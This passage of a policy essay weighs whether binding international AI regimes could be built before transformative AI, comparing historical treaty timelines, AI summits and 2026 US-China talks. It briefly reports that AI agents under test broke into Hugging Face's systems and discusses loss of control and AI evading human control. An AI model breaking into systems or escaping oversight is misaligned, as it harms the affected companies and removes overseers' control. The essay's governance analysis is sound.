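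Narayanan and Kapoor have since made clear what would change their minds. In late 2025 they wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with several of the people who wrote *AI 2027*. Both sides agreed that "strong AGI", if companies built and deployed it in the near future, would not be a normal technology, and that governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI out of public view. They still disagree, largely about whether such systems are close.

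Spending on AI has grown faster than one would expect if organisations were barely adopting it. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini business, multiplied their revenue by 3.2 in 2024 and 4.7 in 2025. In early 2026 their revenue was growing at an annual rate of about eightfold. But this growth may not last. The Wall Street Journal reported that by the end of November 2026 OpenAI's annualised revenue had stayed at about $50 billion for two months. Revenue also measures what customers buy, which may be very different from how much they have reorganised their work.

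METR's assessment is a more serious challenge, because AI companies don't face most of the obstacles that the essay describes. A developer can give a new model to its own researchers almost immediately, without waiting for hospitals, courts or schools to adopt it, and those researchers are unusually good at using it. AI could therefore speed up AI research while most of the economy changed slowly.

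Whether slow adoption would give a staged plan enough time depends on what the plan is for. If governments want rules for labour markets or medical AI, slow adoption may give them decades. If they want to stop a company from building a system that nobody can control, slow adoption elsewhere gives them little extra time, because the danger could arise inside the company. If transformative AI is defined by effects comparable to those of the industrial revolution, it might arrive in the 2040s even if the most dangerous capability appeared in the 2020s. A regime for controlling that capability would have to be in place by the earlier date.

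### Less time between a warning and the danger

Automating AI research could bring transformative AI sooner and leave governments less time to react once the danger is obvious. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) notes that in some economic models, this automation compresses many years of progress into months. CFG warns that progress at this speed could make new rules obsolete within months.

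Suppose an AI system alarms governments when, at the old pace of progress, it would take four more years to build one that nobody can control. If progress instead runs at a constant double speed, an equally clear warning gives governments two years to respond. If progress starts at double speed and the pace doubles again every six months, they have a little under one year.

This compression has limits. Companies must train new models before they can benefit from better algorithms, and the AI Futures Project found that adding this delay to its model made extremely fast transitions less likely. Halstead also allowed for unknown steps that nobody can speed up. In a quarter of his simulated runs, he required at least six months between an automated coder and AI that matches top experts at virtually everything, though six months is still very little time for diplomacy.

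Governments may also learn of the warning late. In an August 2026 report, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and the company thought it plausible that it had exceeded that level. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed its early warning threshold. This finding became public in November, almost four months later.

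A four-month delay would hardly matter if governments had ten years to respond, but in the example with accelerating progress, it would use up more than a third of their time. The remaining seven or eight months would be much less than the 31 months the high seas agreement took to go from a finished text to binding law.

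## How long international regimes take to build

The premise that binding regimes take much longer to build than AI may allow is about regimes in general, so the high seas agreement alone is not enough to test it. The eight regimes below cover nuclear energy, chemical weapons, the ozone layer and satellite communications. Intelsat, probably the least familiar, was an organisation through which governments and telecommunications companies jointly owned a global satellite system. It began under a temporary agreement and later moved to a permanent one.

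| Regime | Talks begin | Text adopted or opened for signature | Entry into force | First inspections or controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA Statute | March 1954 | October 1956 | July 1957 | 1962 |
| Intelsat, interim | Between August 1962 and July 1964 | August 1964 | August 1964 | April 1965 (first satellite) |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | August 1965 | July 1968 | March 1970 | 1972 |
| Intelsat, permanent | February 1969 | August 1971 | February 1973 | Already operating |
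| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980 | September 1992 | April 1997 | By June 1997 |
| Vienna Convention (ozone) | January 1982 | March 1985 | September 1988 | None of its own |
| Montreal Protocol (ozone) | December 1986 | September 1987 | January 1989 | July 1989 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | January 1994 | September 1996 | Not in force | None on site |

Some of these dates involve a choice. The IAEA (2016) traces its origins to President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace speech of December 1953, but American officials first gave the Soviet Union an outline of a statute in March 1954. Talks on Intelsat can't have started much before August 1962, when Congress passed the law that created the American satellite company COMSAT. They were well advanced by July 1964, when 19 countries attended a conference on the agreements, according to *Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial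 Communications Satellite System* (1965). The 1972 date for the Non-Proliferation Treaty is when the first agreement covering all of a country's nuclear material took effect, although inspectors were already visiting individual facilities under older agreements.

The same dates give the length of each phase:

| Regime | Talks to text | Text to entry into force | Entry into force to first inspections or controls | Total |
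|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA Statute | 2 years 7 months | 9 months | About 5 years | About 8 years |
| Intelsat, interim | 2 years at most | None | 8 months | Under 3 years |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | About 3 years | 1 year 8 months | About 2 years | 6–7 years |
| Intelsat, permanent | 2 years 6 months | 1 year 6 months | None | 4 years |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 12 years | 4 years 8 months | About 1 month | About 17 years |
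| Vienna Convention | 3 years 2 months | 3 years 6 months | No controls | 6 years 8 months to entry into force |
| Montreal Protocol | 9 months | 1 year 4 months | 6 months | 2 years 7 months |
| Test-Ban Treaty | 2 years 8 months | Over 30 years so far | – | Unfinished |

The three regimes that send inspectors into other countries took between 6 and 17 years to build. The two that took less than three years, the Montreal Protocol and Intelsat, had no inspectors. States report their own production and trade under the Montreal Protocol, and Intelsat only had to put a satellite into orbit. A regime meant to stop a dangerous training run would need outside checking, so the three slower regimes are the better comparison, although they are too few to give a reliable average.

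The Montreal Protocol also looks faster than it was, because its negotiators could build on the Vienna Convention. The ozone regime took seven and a half years from the start of the Vienna talks to the first binding limits. That is the fairer figure to compare with a staged plan, which also starts with a framework.

### Where the years went

Drafting was rarely the main problem. In seven of the eight cases, governments produced a text within little more than three years of starting talks. The exception is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took 12 years to negotiate, according to the UN's disarmament office, UNODA. It bans an entire class of weapons and has elaborate verification rules, and SIPRI's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997) called it the most comprehensive disarmament treaty ever negotiated. But the talks also ran through the last decade of the Cold War, and nobody can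 say exactly how many of the 12 years were spent on difficult drafting and how many on waiting for the superpowers to agree.

In the IAEA's case, it is easier to separate the time spent drafting from the time spent waiting for the Soviet Union to take part. The Soviet Union rejected the American proposal in 1954, so the United States and its allies began drafting without Soviet participation. Moscow joined the negotiations in July 1955. The US State Department's *Working Level Meeting on the Draft Statute* (1956) records that twelve countries, including the Soviet Union, approved a revised draft on 18 April 1956. That October, 81 countries adopted the final text. Once the Soviet Union was willing to take part, countries agreed on the text in 15 months, including the time to consult dozens of other governments.

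The test ban involved a much longer wait. The Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva forum where states negotiate arms control treaties, set up a body on the subject in 1982. According to UNODA's *History of the Treaty*, a dispute over that body's mandate then blocked progress for years. Serious negotiations began only in January 1994. The treaty took 14 years to write if counted from 1982, but under three if counted from 1994. In the timing condition, most of that difference belongs to W, the wait for willing governments, rather than to L.

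Ratification can take longer than writing the treaty. The chemical weapons text opened for signature in January 1993 and took three years and nine months to collect the 65 ratifications it needed. The convention then required a further wait of 180 days. In *Russia and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Kisselev, a Russian diplomat in The Hague, wrote that ratification was slow because other arms control initiatives and the expansion of NATO had distracted governments, and because the commission preparing the new organisation had failed to solve many of the problems left to it. Some of the ratification period was therefore still spent waiting for agreement.

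Building the organisation was the longest phase for the IAEA. Grumm, a former head of the agency's inspection department, writes in the history *IAEA safeguards* that in 1959 the safeguards division had five professionals and two secretaries, with no inspectors and nothing to inspect. The agency's board approved the first rules in 1961, which covered only smaller reactors. Inspectors made their first visit in 1962, to a research reactor in Norway.

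Counting a regime as working from its first inspection also understates how long it takes to build. In 1970 the agency had 40 inspectors, who made 172 inspections. When the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect that year, the agency drew up a model safeguards agreement within months, helped by its earlier experience. But it needed several years to turn phrases such as "timely detection" into numbers that inspectors could use. Japan and the countries of Euratom, the European nuclear community, ratified the treaty only in 1975 and 1976. Their facilities then came under safeguards faster than the agency could hire and train staff. By Grumm's account, most of these problems were not resolved until the early 1980s, more than ten years after the treaty took effect.

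Governments can avoid much of this delay by building the organisation while they wait for ratifications. A preparatory commission wrote procedures and set up infrastructure for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) before the convention took effect. Inspectors were at work in Utah by the start of June 1997, about five weeks after entry into force, and the OPCW's first annual report listed 125 completed inspections. If the chemical weapons inspectorate had started from nothing in April 1997 and taken as long as the IAEA's, the total would have been about 22 years. The test-ban monitoring system takes the same approach further.

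### Legal devices that save time

The simplest way to shorten the formal phases of a treaty is to require few ratifications. The IAEA's Statute needed 18, including at least three of five leading nuclear countries. It took effect nine months after its adoption, by which time 26 countries had ratified it, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA celebrates 60th anniversary* (2017). The test ban, by contrast, requires ratification by all 44 states on a fixed list, and nine have not ratified it, including the United States, China, Russia and India. The signatories are nevertheless complying with the ban, as Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later* (2026) notes. However, the treaty allows on-site inspections only after it enters into force.

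An AI treaty could require very few ratifications to enter into force. According to UN India's *AI explained*, the UN's scientific panel estimates that the United States has about three quarters of the computing power behind the world's leading AI supercomputers and China about 15%. Two ratifications could therefore cover roughly 90% of that computing power. A low threshold removes the wait for dozens of other countries, but it doesn't help if the United States or China refuses, and both are among the nine countries whose failure to ratify keeps the nuclear test ban treaty from entering into force.

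Voting can also get a text past a single objector. In August 1996 India blocked the test-ban treaty in the Conference on Disarmament, which works by consensus. Australia took the identical text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it 19 days later. The treaty is still not in force, because India is one of several countries that have not ratified it and whose ratification it requires.

Provisional application lets a state carry out a treaty before it has finished its domestic approval. The Intelsat interim agreement allowed this. Under the terms in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), it took effect once only two governments had signed without reserving the right to approve it later, which happened on 20 August 1964, the day it opened for signature. A government that still needed approval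 at home could declare that it was applying the agreement provisionally, and it then counted as a party. However, a provisional commitment is usually easier to leave, and a government may lack the legal power to impose new duties on private companies until its parliament has acted.

The Intelsat agreement was also interim. Governments started with temporary rules and agreed to settle the permanent ones later, including whether there should be a permanent organisation with its own conference and staff. They hoped to have a permanent agreement in force by 1 January 1970, but it took effect on 12 February 1973, according to the UN Treaty Series' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization*. The three-year delay did little damage because the temporary rules stayed in force until the permanent ones replaced them.

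Intelsat had advantages that an AI treaty might lack. The United States had a commanding lead in the technology and received 61% of the votes. Later members could dilute the original shares by no more than 17%, so the American share could never fall below about 51%. Other countries accepted this partly because they wanted access to the satellites. Forethought, a research organisation, has sketched a similar "Intelsat for AGI". The United States would hold 52% of a joint project to build AGI, and permanent arrangements would follow within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. The note cautions that many of its specifics are probably wrong. Temporary terms might suit a project like this, which offers members a share in something valuable. A treaty that mainly requires the leading countries to stop doing something would be harder to get accepted, even if its terms were temporary.

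In the United States, executive agreements are faster to approve than treaties, which need the consent of two thirds of the senators present. A president can conclude some international agreements on existing legal authority, or with ordinary majorities in both houses of Congress. Richard Nixon used the second method for the 1972 interim agreement with the Soviet Union on strategic missiles, part of SALT I. He and Leonid Brezhnev signed it in May, and it was in force by October. But a later president can usually abandon such an agreement more easily than a policy written into domestic law. A president without statutory power to restrict AI companies would also have to ask Congress for it.

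Once a regime exists, tacit acceptance can speed up technical changes to it. A change takes effect on a set date unless enough parties object, as under the main convention on safety at sea. Ordinary amendments can be very slow. The IAEA's *Statute* lists only three that have come into force since 1957, in 1963, 1973 and 1989, though governments may have wanted few others. Delay would matter more for AI. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, an amendment to a training threshold that takes two years to ratify will take effect when the old limit is already nine times too high. Tacit acceptance suits numerical limits like this one, but governments are unlikely to accept major new obligations this way. Even the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which extended the Montreal Protocol to another group of chemicals, went through ratification.

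A treaty negotiated in nine months, like the Montreal Protocol, and in force on signature, like the Intelsat agreement, would be binding within a year. The premise that regimes are slow to build is therefore too strong if it means that the law itself takes many years. It is more convincing about inspection, because however quickly a treaty takes effect, inspectors still have to be trained and the parties still have to settle what they should measure.

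### Treaties missing from the table

Any list like this has a selection bias, because treaties that governments never finished writing have no adoption date. The UN General Assembly called in 1993 for a ban on producing fissile material for nuclear weapons, and governments have still not concluded one. Negotiators worked on inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention from 1995 until 2001, when the United States rejected the draft and the talks collapsed. Averages that omit such cases make building a regime look faster and more certain than it is. Leaving out the test ban because it has no final date would have the same effect.

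Successful regimes may also follow earlier attempts that failed. *The origins of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (Goldschmidt, 1977) begins with the attempts to control nuclear energy between 1946 and 1948, all of which failed. Counting from 1946, it took 16 years to reach the first IAEA inspection, rather than 8. By then the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and France had all tested nuclear weapons.

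Other biases work in the opposite direction. Well-known arms control treaties deal with unusually difficult subjects, and governments sometimes move much faster after a shock, as when they adopted two conventions within five months of the Chernobyl disaster in 1986. The totals also include years in which important governments were unwilling to agree, so they overstate L. But for a plan that begins before governments are willing, the relevant time is W + L, and the failures show that W can last indefinitely.

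### The AI record from 2023 to 2026

Governments held their first AI summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. There, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration recognising that AI could cause catastrophic harm. They also supported an international scientific report on AI safety. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. These promises were voluntary, but they did cover developers' conduct.

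Later summits moved further from restraint. The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the main declaration in Paris in February 2025. The next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, was about AI's "impact". *Global AI governance at a crossroads*, an Arab News opinion piece comparing the two meetings, describes a widening split over whether great powers will accept shared rules at all, and an American government that accepts voluntary coordination. Four summits over more than two years produced declarations, company promises and a scientific report, but no binding limit and no negotiations towards one.

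The UN process moved steadily in the same period. Member states agreed in September 2024 to create a dialogue on AI governance and a scientific panel, according to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance officially launched*. They settled the terms of both bodies in August 2025. The panel of 40 experts first met on 3 March 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, and published its first report on 1 July. The experts wrote their report in four months, but governments had taken eleven months to agree on the terms of two bodies with no power over developers. That was two months longer than negotiators took to write the whole Montreal Protocol.

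The main warning in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* is that safeguards can't keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The panel also raises a version of the Collingridge dilemma, in which clear evidence may come too late to act on. Its co-chair, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, said that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). The panel counted more than 40 existing governance frameworks and guidelines, and found that people rarely test whether they work. It wants stronger independent evaluation and common standards (The Next Web, *UN’s first global AI science panel warns the window to govern the*, 2026).

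The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI can also respond to events. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By 21 September the panel had released a brief on the incident, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), which lists three conditions that were all present: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. The brief came within months and is close to the early warning that the UN's advisers had hoped for in 2024, though it obliged no government to act.

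The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. More than 3,000 people took part, including over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The summary appeared in September. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas in which the co-chairs saw views converging:

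- AI holds great promise for development, if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build real capacity to use it.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills still determine which countries benefit.
- Governments must protect human rights, and especially children, throughout the life of an AI system.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

These are reasonable conclusions for a meeting of 163 countries, most of which have no leading AI developer and worry more about access. None of them concerns inspection, enforcement or limits on dangerous development. The co-chairs acknowledged that views differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". Despite the high attendance, there is little sign that the meeting brought the later stages closer.

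The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Its co-chairs, the ambassadors of South Korea and of Saint Kitts and Nevis, must also hold consultations among governments to reach "common understandings on priority areas". These will feed into a review of the UN's digital agreement in September 2027, according to NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). Governments would then still be in the pre-negotiation stage almost four years after Bletchley.

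These plans do not call for treaty talks. Suppose, optimistically, that the September 2027 review led to them anyway. A regime that matched the Montreal Protocol's 31 months would apply its first controls in April 2030, while one that took as long as the Non-Proliferation Treaty would begin full inspections around 2034. Kwa's date of about 2032 for nearly complete automation of AI research falls between those dates, and the AI Futures Project's forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is earlier than both.

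## Whether governments lack time or willingness

The treaty totals include years in which an important government did not want an agreement. Critics of the timelines objection can therefore reply that unwillingness causes the delay, since governments move quickly once they want an agreement and until then will leave even a finished text unused. On this view, W matters far more than L. If the United States and China will not accept limits before transformative AI arrives, W is greater than T, and cutting the lag to a single day would not help.

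The reply does little to help supporters of the staged plan. If governments stay unwilling, a panel and a dialogue can meet for thirty years without becoming an inspectorate. Long timelines would help only if something made governments willing in the meantime.

### How fast willing governments move

Several treaties fit the view that governments lack willingness rather than time. Countries settled the IAEA's Statute 15 months after the Soviet Union joined the talks, and wrote the Montreal Protocol in nine months. *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, by the AI policy writer Leicht, adds the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. An expensive race to build warships had continued after the First World War despite good arguments for stopping it. In Leicht's account, it ended only when Britain could no longer afford it and the United States had little need for more naval power. The conference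 opened in November 1921, and the delegates signed the treaty less than three months later.

If we infer that governments were willing from the fact that they agreed quickly, the claim that willing governments move quickly is circular. A fairer test is to look for separate signs of willingness, such as a government joining talks it had refused to join. The Soviet Union showed willingness in this sense when it changed course in 1955. The governments that ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty did too, but they then waited years while the IAEA worked out how to inspect them. The reply therefore explains delays in writing treaties better than delays in starting inspections. The naval treaty avoided those delays because it had no inspectors, and battleships are hard to hide.

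Leicht's preferred model is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Political will made that deal possible, but it would have taken much longer to work without an existing inspectorate. The deal covered one risk from one country, and the United States, China and Russia all supported it. Six months after the parties concluded it, the IAEA confirmed that Iran had taken the first required steps. The agency could do this so soon because it already had inspectors, methods and long experience in Iran.

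Strong evidence supports the claim that unwilling governments ignore prepared texts. The text of the nuclear test ban treaty was finished in 1996, but the treaty is still not in force. The United States rejected a draft on inspecting biological weapons facilities after six years of negotiation.

### Why the United States and China hold back

Leicht argues that the United States needs little from an AI treaty. American companies build most of the leading models, and the US government controls much of the supply of AI chips, so no agreement can work without the United States. But if American politicians wanted to change how companies develop or deploy AI, they could do most of it through federal or state law. The US government has no regulatory standard that it wants other countries to copy. It may want factories, military bases or intelligence from its partners, but it doesn't want them to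 regulate AI more.

Wilkinson and colleagues give nearly the same explanation as Leicht, so their agreement adds little independent evidence. They also blame international institutions for lacking the power to enforce rules and the technical staff to keep up with companies. They think better-designed summits can't solve these problems.

Leicht's argument works best for harms that a country can control at home, and is weaker for a race in which American safety depends partly on what Chinese companies do. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown of AI development but warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman also slowed his company's work that month. If the nearest Chinese company could catch up in about six months,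 an American government that wanted a longer pause would need China to give it confidence that Chinese developers were pausing too.

China has its own reasons to refuse. Wilkinson and colleagues write that it cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential training processes or model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. Leicht thinks the United States has much the same problem. Countries have harmonised rules for other civilian technologies without sharing security secrets, but AI inspections might expose such secrets, which makes an AI treaty more like a disarmament treaty.

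The terms of a deal could be as hard to accept as the inspections. The legal scholar Peter Salib argues that China won't join a deal to slow AI development if this leaves it permanently in second place. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), he recommends that the United States threaten "throttling" to bring about a deal that binds both sides. But the American government seems to favour the unequal arrangement that Salib expects China to refuse. In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that American companies needed to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

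Leicht also points out that governments keep changing their minds about what AI is. The European Union's AI Act began as a technical law on what seemed a marginal issue. When AI became politically important, ministers and heads of government took over from the specialists, reopened their compromises, and nearly abandoned the law. Treaty talks could be disrupted in the same way if they began with deepfakes and jobs and later turned to military advantage.

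This is a problem for the timing condition, which treats W as a date after which governments stay willing. If willingness comes and goes, a regime must be working before governments lose interest and before transformative AI arrives. Suppose the United States and China are willing for only 18 months. They could complete a regime with a one-year lag, but not one with the Montreal Protocol's 31-month lag, even if transformative AI is decades away. So a short lag may matter most when willingness is scarce, which is the opposite of what the reply suggests.

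### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before December. After the first meeting, in Beijing in May, the specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* considered the newly announced consultation channels promising but uncertain. By the Washington summit in September, the two countries had held what Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, calls their first AI dialogue, though Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails at the time. Biden administration officials had already met Chinese counterparts on AI in Geneva in 2024.

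The September summit produced the Super Intelligence Dialogue and an agreement to set up an incident channel. The White House announced both measures in a fact sheet (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026), and Chinese state media also announced them (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026), so both governments had publicly committed to them. Neither measure limited what a developer could build. Earlier in September, Trump had said, "Whoever wins with AI wins." Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that competition makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

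On 10 November, Bessent said the two countries would use the dialogue to share methods for testing AI and to create a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that officials still hadn't said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning. The channel's usefulness in an emergency would depend on those details.

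Trump and Xi then met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told the broadcaster NBC that they favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day he said he opposed strong regulation and would not allow it. Bessent said one of the trip's main achievements was the understanding that humans must be involved in major military decisions. This extends the agreement Joe Biden and Xi reached in November 2024 that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions no military commitment. It reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control.

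Three days before the meeting, the United States had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. The restrictions are better evidence of American priorities than the friendly words in Shenzhen, because they cost American companies sales. The government was willing to accept those lost sales for an advantage over China, but had not yet offered to give up anything for joint restraint.

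The next session of the dialogue was due by the end of November. *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri in Caixin on 24 November, still described it as upcoming. Abiri proposed that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. That would bring the talks closer to regulation, though still some way from limits on training. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

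Trump and Xi created a joint Board of Trade in May, and it first met on 13 November, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). The two governments can evidently create a working body in six months, and the AI dialogue began no more slowly. But the board has a plan, not yet finalised, to reduce tariffs on about $30 billion of goods in each direction, while the AI dialogue has no comparable proposal to discuss for limiting development. This supports the view that speed isn't the main obstacle.

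Stanford University's AI100 project, which reviews AI's effects on society about every five years, concluded in November that international talks on AI safety had brought no progress, according to Kommersant's *Пятилетний цикл переговоров по безопасности ИИ не принес прогресса* (2026). The project criticised the United States and China for treating AI as a competition they must win, and found that discussion had moved from safety to economic benefits.

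Xi's public statements are somewhat more encouraging. At the Washington summit he spoke of a responsibility to keep AI under human control, as ABC News reported, and he repeated the point in Shenzhen. But these statements don't commit China to any particular limit, and letting foreign inspectors into a data centre would be much harder than calling for human control.

American willingness may depend heavily on the president. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but Congress can't make a president negotiate a treaty. If Trump keeps rejecting binding limits until he leaves office in January 2029, W is at least two years. A regime as quick as the Montreal Protocol would then apply its first controls in August 2031, shortly before Kwa's date of about 2032 for the near-complete automation of AI research. Trump could change his mind much sooner, and his endorsement of minimum guardrails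 was a small step from his position in September. His successor could also reject binding limits.

### Whether restraint is in each country's interest

In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026), published on the law and security site Just Security, Craig Martin and Michael Kelly dispute the idea that the race forces the United States and China to continue. They argue that mutual restraint on the most advanced AI is the rational choice for each state. Whether they are right depends on what each country thinks it would gain by racing while the other held back.

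Suppose each country can either restrain its developers or race. The following invented numbers show how much one country values each outcome.

| | The other restrains | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| This country restrains | 3 | 0 |
| This country races | 2 or 4 | 1 |

If the country thinks that the winner of a race might lose control of its own AI, it may value racing alone at only 2. It then prefers to show restraint if the other country does, but to race if the other country races. Let p be the probability it assigns to the other's restraint. Restraint is worth 3p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so restraint is better if p is above one half. Both countries could sincerely prefer mutual restraint and still race because neither trusted the other enough.

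If the country thinks the winner gets a decisive advantage, it may value racing alone at 4. Racing is then worth 4p + (1 − p), or 1 + 3p, which is always more than the 3p it expects from restraint, so it does better to race even if it trusts the other country to hold back. Inspection could still help if it caught cheating early enough for the other country to resume its own programme. If the chance of this is d, cheating is worth d + 4(1 − d), or 4 − 3d. Keeping the agreement is worth 3, so the country does better to comply if d is above one third.

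Trump's remark that whoever wins with AI wins is closer to the second view, while Xi's calls to keep AI under human control are closer to the first. Evidence that developers can lose control of AI may therefore increase governments' willingness to cooperate more than appeals do, because it lowers the value of winning. Inspection matters in both cases. Wagman's *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026) argues that a pact could work without trust if it had shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Martin and Kelly's *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026) claims that governments can constrain advanced AI development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

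The example assumes that both countries value mutual restraint equally, which Salib's argument makes doubtful. If an agreement fixed China in second place, Chinese leaders might value mutual restraint at 1, no more than they value a race. They would then have no reason to sign, even if inspection were perfect. The United States would have to offer better terms or make racing less attractive.

### Whether preparation can make governments willing

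Preparation could clearly shorten L. Some of its supporters hope it would also bring W forward, because workable verification would remove a reason to refuse. If inspectors could check compliance with a limit without seeing a company's model weights, China's concern about secrecy would be easier to address. In the payoff example, better inspection also raises d, so it could persuade a country to comply when it would otherwise cheat.

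In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where each could detect violations without on-site inspections. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on how to inspect for them. This suggests that governments more readily accept limits they can verify. But verification may not be enough, since the later ban on all nuclear tests is still not in force even though its monitoring network already works.

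For AI, it is conjecture that better verification methods would make governments more willing to agree. Leicht accepts that researchers have made verification technically possible, but says they haven't made it trustworthy to suspicious governments. A country may also cite secrecy when its real reason for refusing is that it expects to win, in which case solving the secrecy problem would just reveal another objection. Verification doesn't appear in the reported outcomes of the 2026 summits, so they give no sign that better methods would change either government's decision.

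A concrete text might also help by giving advocates something specific to ask for. A legislator can't vote for "international cooperation on AI", but can demand that the president propose a particular limit with a particular inspection method. The history of the test ban offers some support for this. When India blocked the treaty in Geneva, Australia could take it to the UN General Assembly within weeks because a finished text already existed. But this helped governments that already wanted the treaty and did not win over India. A specific text can also give opponents something to reject, as the United States did with the draft on biological weapons after years of detailed work.

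Leicht doubts that any text could create willingness, but he still wants proposals ready "in the drawer". He expects leaders to act only after a shock, in rushed summits with little time for expert advice. They would need narrow measures they could adopt separately, written in language that labour or security officials already use. Wilkinson and colleagues also recommend preparing treaty frameworks for use after a crisis. Both arguments are about using willingness once it appears, and neither provides much evidence that preparation produces it.

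Joint testing could have a more direct effect on what governments want. If American and Chinese researchers used the same methods and both found that a model evaded human control, their leaders would have less reason to dismiss the result as a rival's propaganda. That might lower the value a country places on victory from 4 to 2. The dialogue that Bessent described could begin this work without a treaty. However, the same tests might show each government how powerful it would be if it controlled the next generation of AI, and make it more eager to win.

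## Treaty texts drafted before they are wanted

An off-the-shelf treaty is an agreement drafted before there is political demand for it, so that governments can adopt it quickly when demand appears. A finished text is unlikely to make governments willing to sign, but it could save time once they are. Wilkinson and colleagues write that draft agreements on arms control, finance, climate and trade sit in government offices until an emergency or a scandal creates an opportunity to adopt them. They want similar drafts for AI, because leaders in a crisis have little time to negotiate from scratch.

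They set three requirements for a text of this kind:

1. States fix the core of the agreement in advance. By the first full draft they should agree on its scope, main obligations and wording, and in general terms on how to handle compliance.
2. The rest is modular. Negotiators can choose the parts that suit the crisis, such as the sectors and institutions involved, and amend them later.
3. The organisations that carry out the agreement are ready to use enforcement mechanisms that already exist, alone or together with new ones.

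Wilkinson and colleagues would postpone the hardest questions, including enforcement, burden-sharing and limits on sovereignty, until governments approve the treaty and bring it into force. States could therefore support the drafting without committing money or settling their worst disagreements.

This makes a draft easier to write, but it also postpones work until governments want a treaty, when time is scarcest. It also fits poorly with the first requirement, since states can't agree on compliance even in general terms if they postpone the subject. Wilkinson and colleagues themselves complain that in the Pandemic Agreement, which governments recently adopted at the World Health Assembly, guidance on sharing vaccines and paying for preparedness is either missing or non-binding. An AI treaty that left inspection until last could turn out the same way.

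The third requirement is difficult to meet for AI because no international body inspects AI developers. Even without a treaty, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to shocks caused by AI, and the UN's technology office could write protocols for cross-border incidents. These steps would help governments manage a crisis but would not limit what a developer can train.

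### The fullest draft for AI

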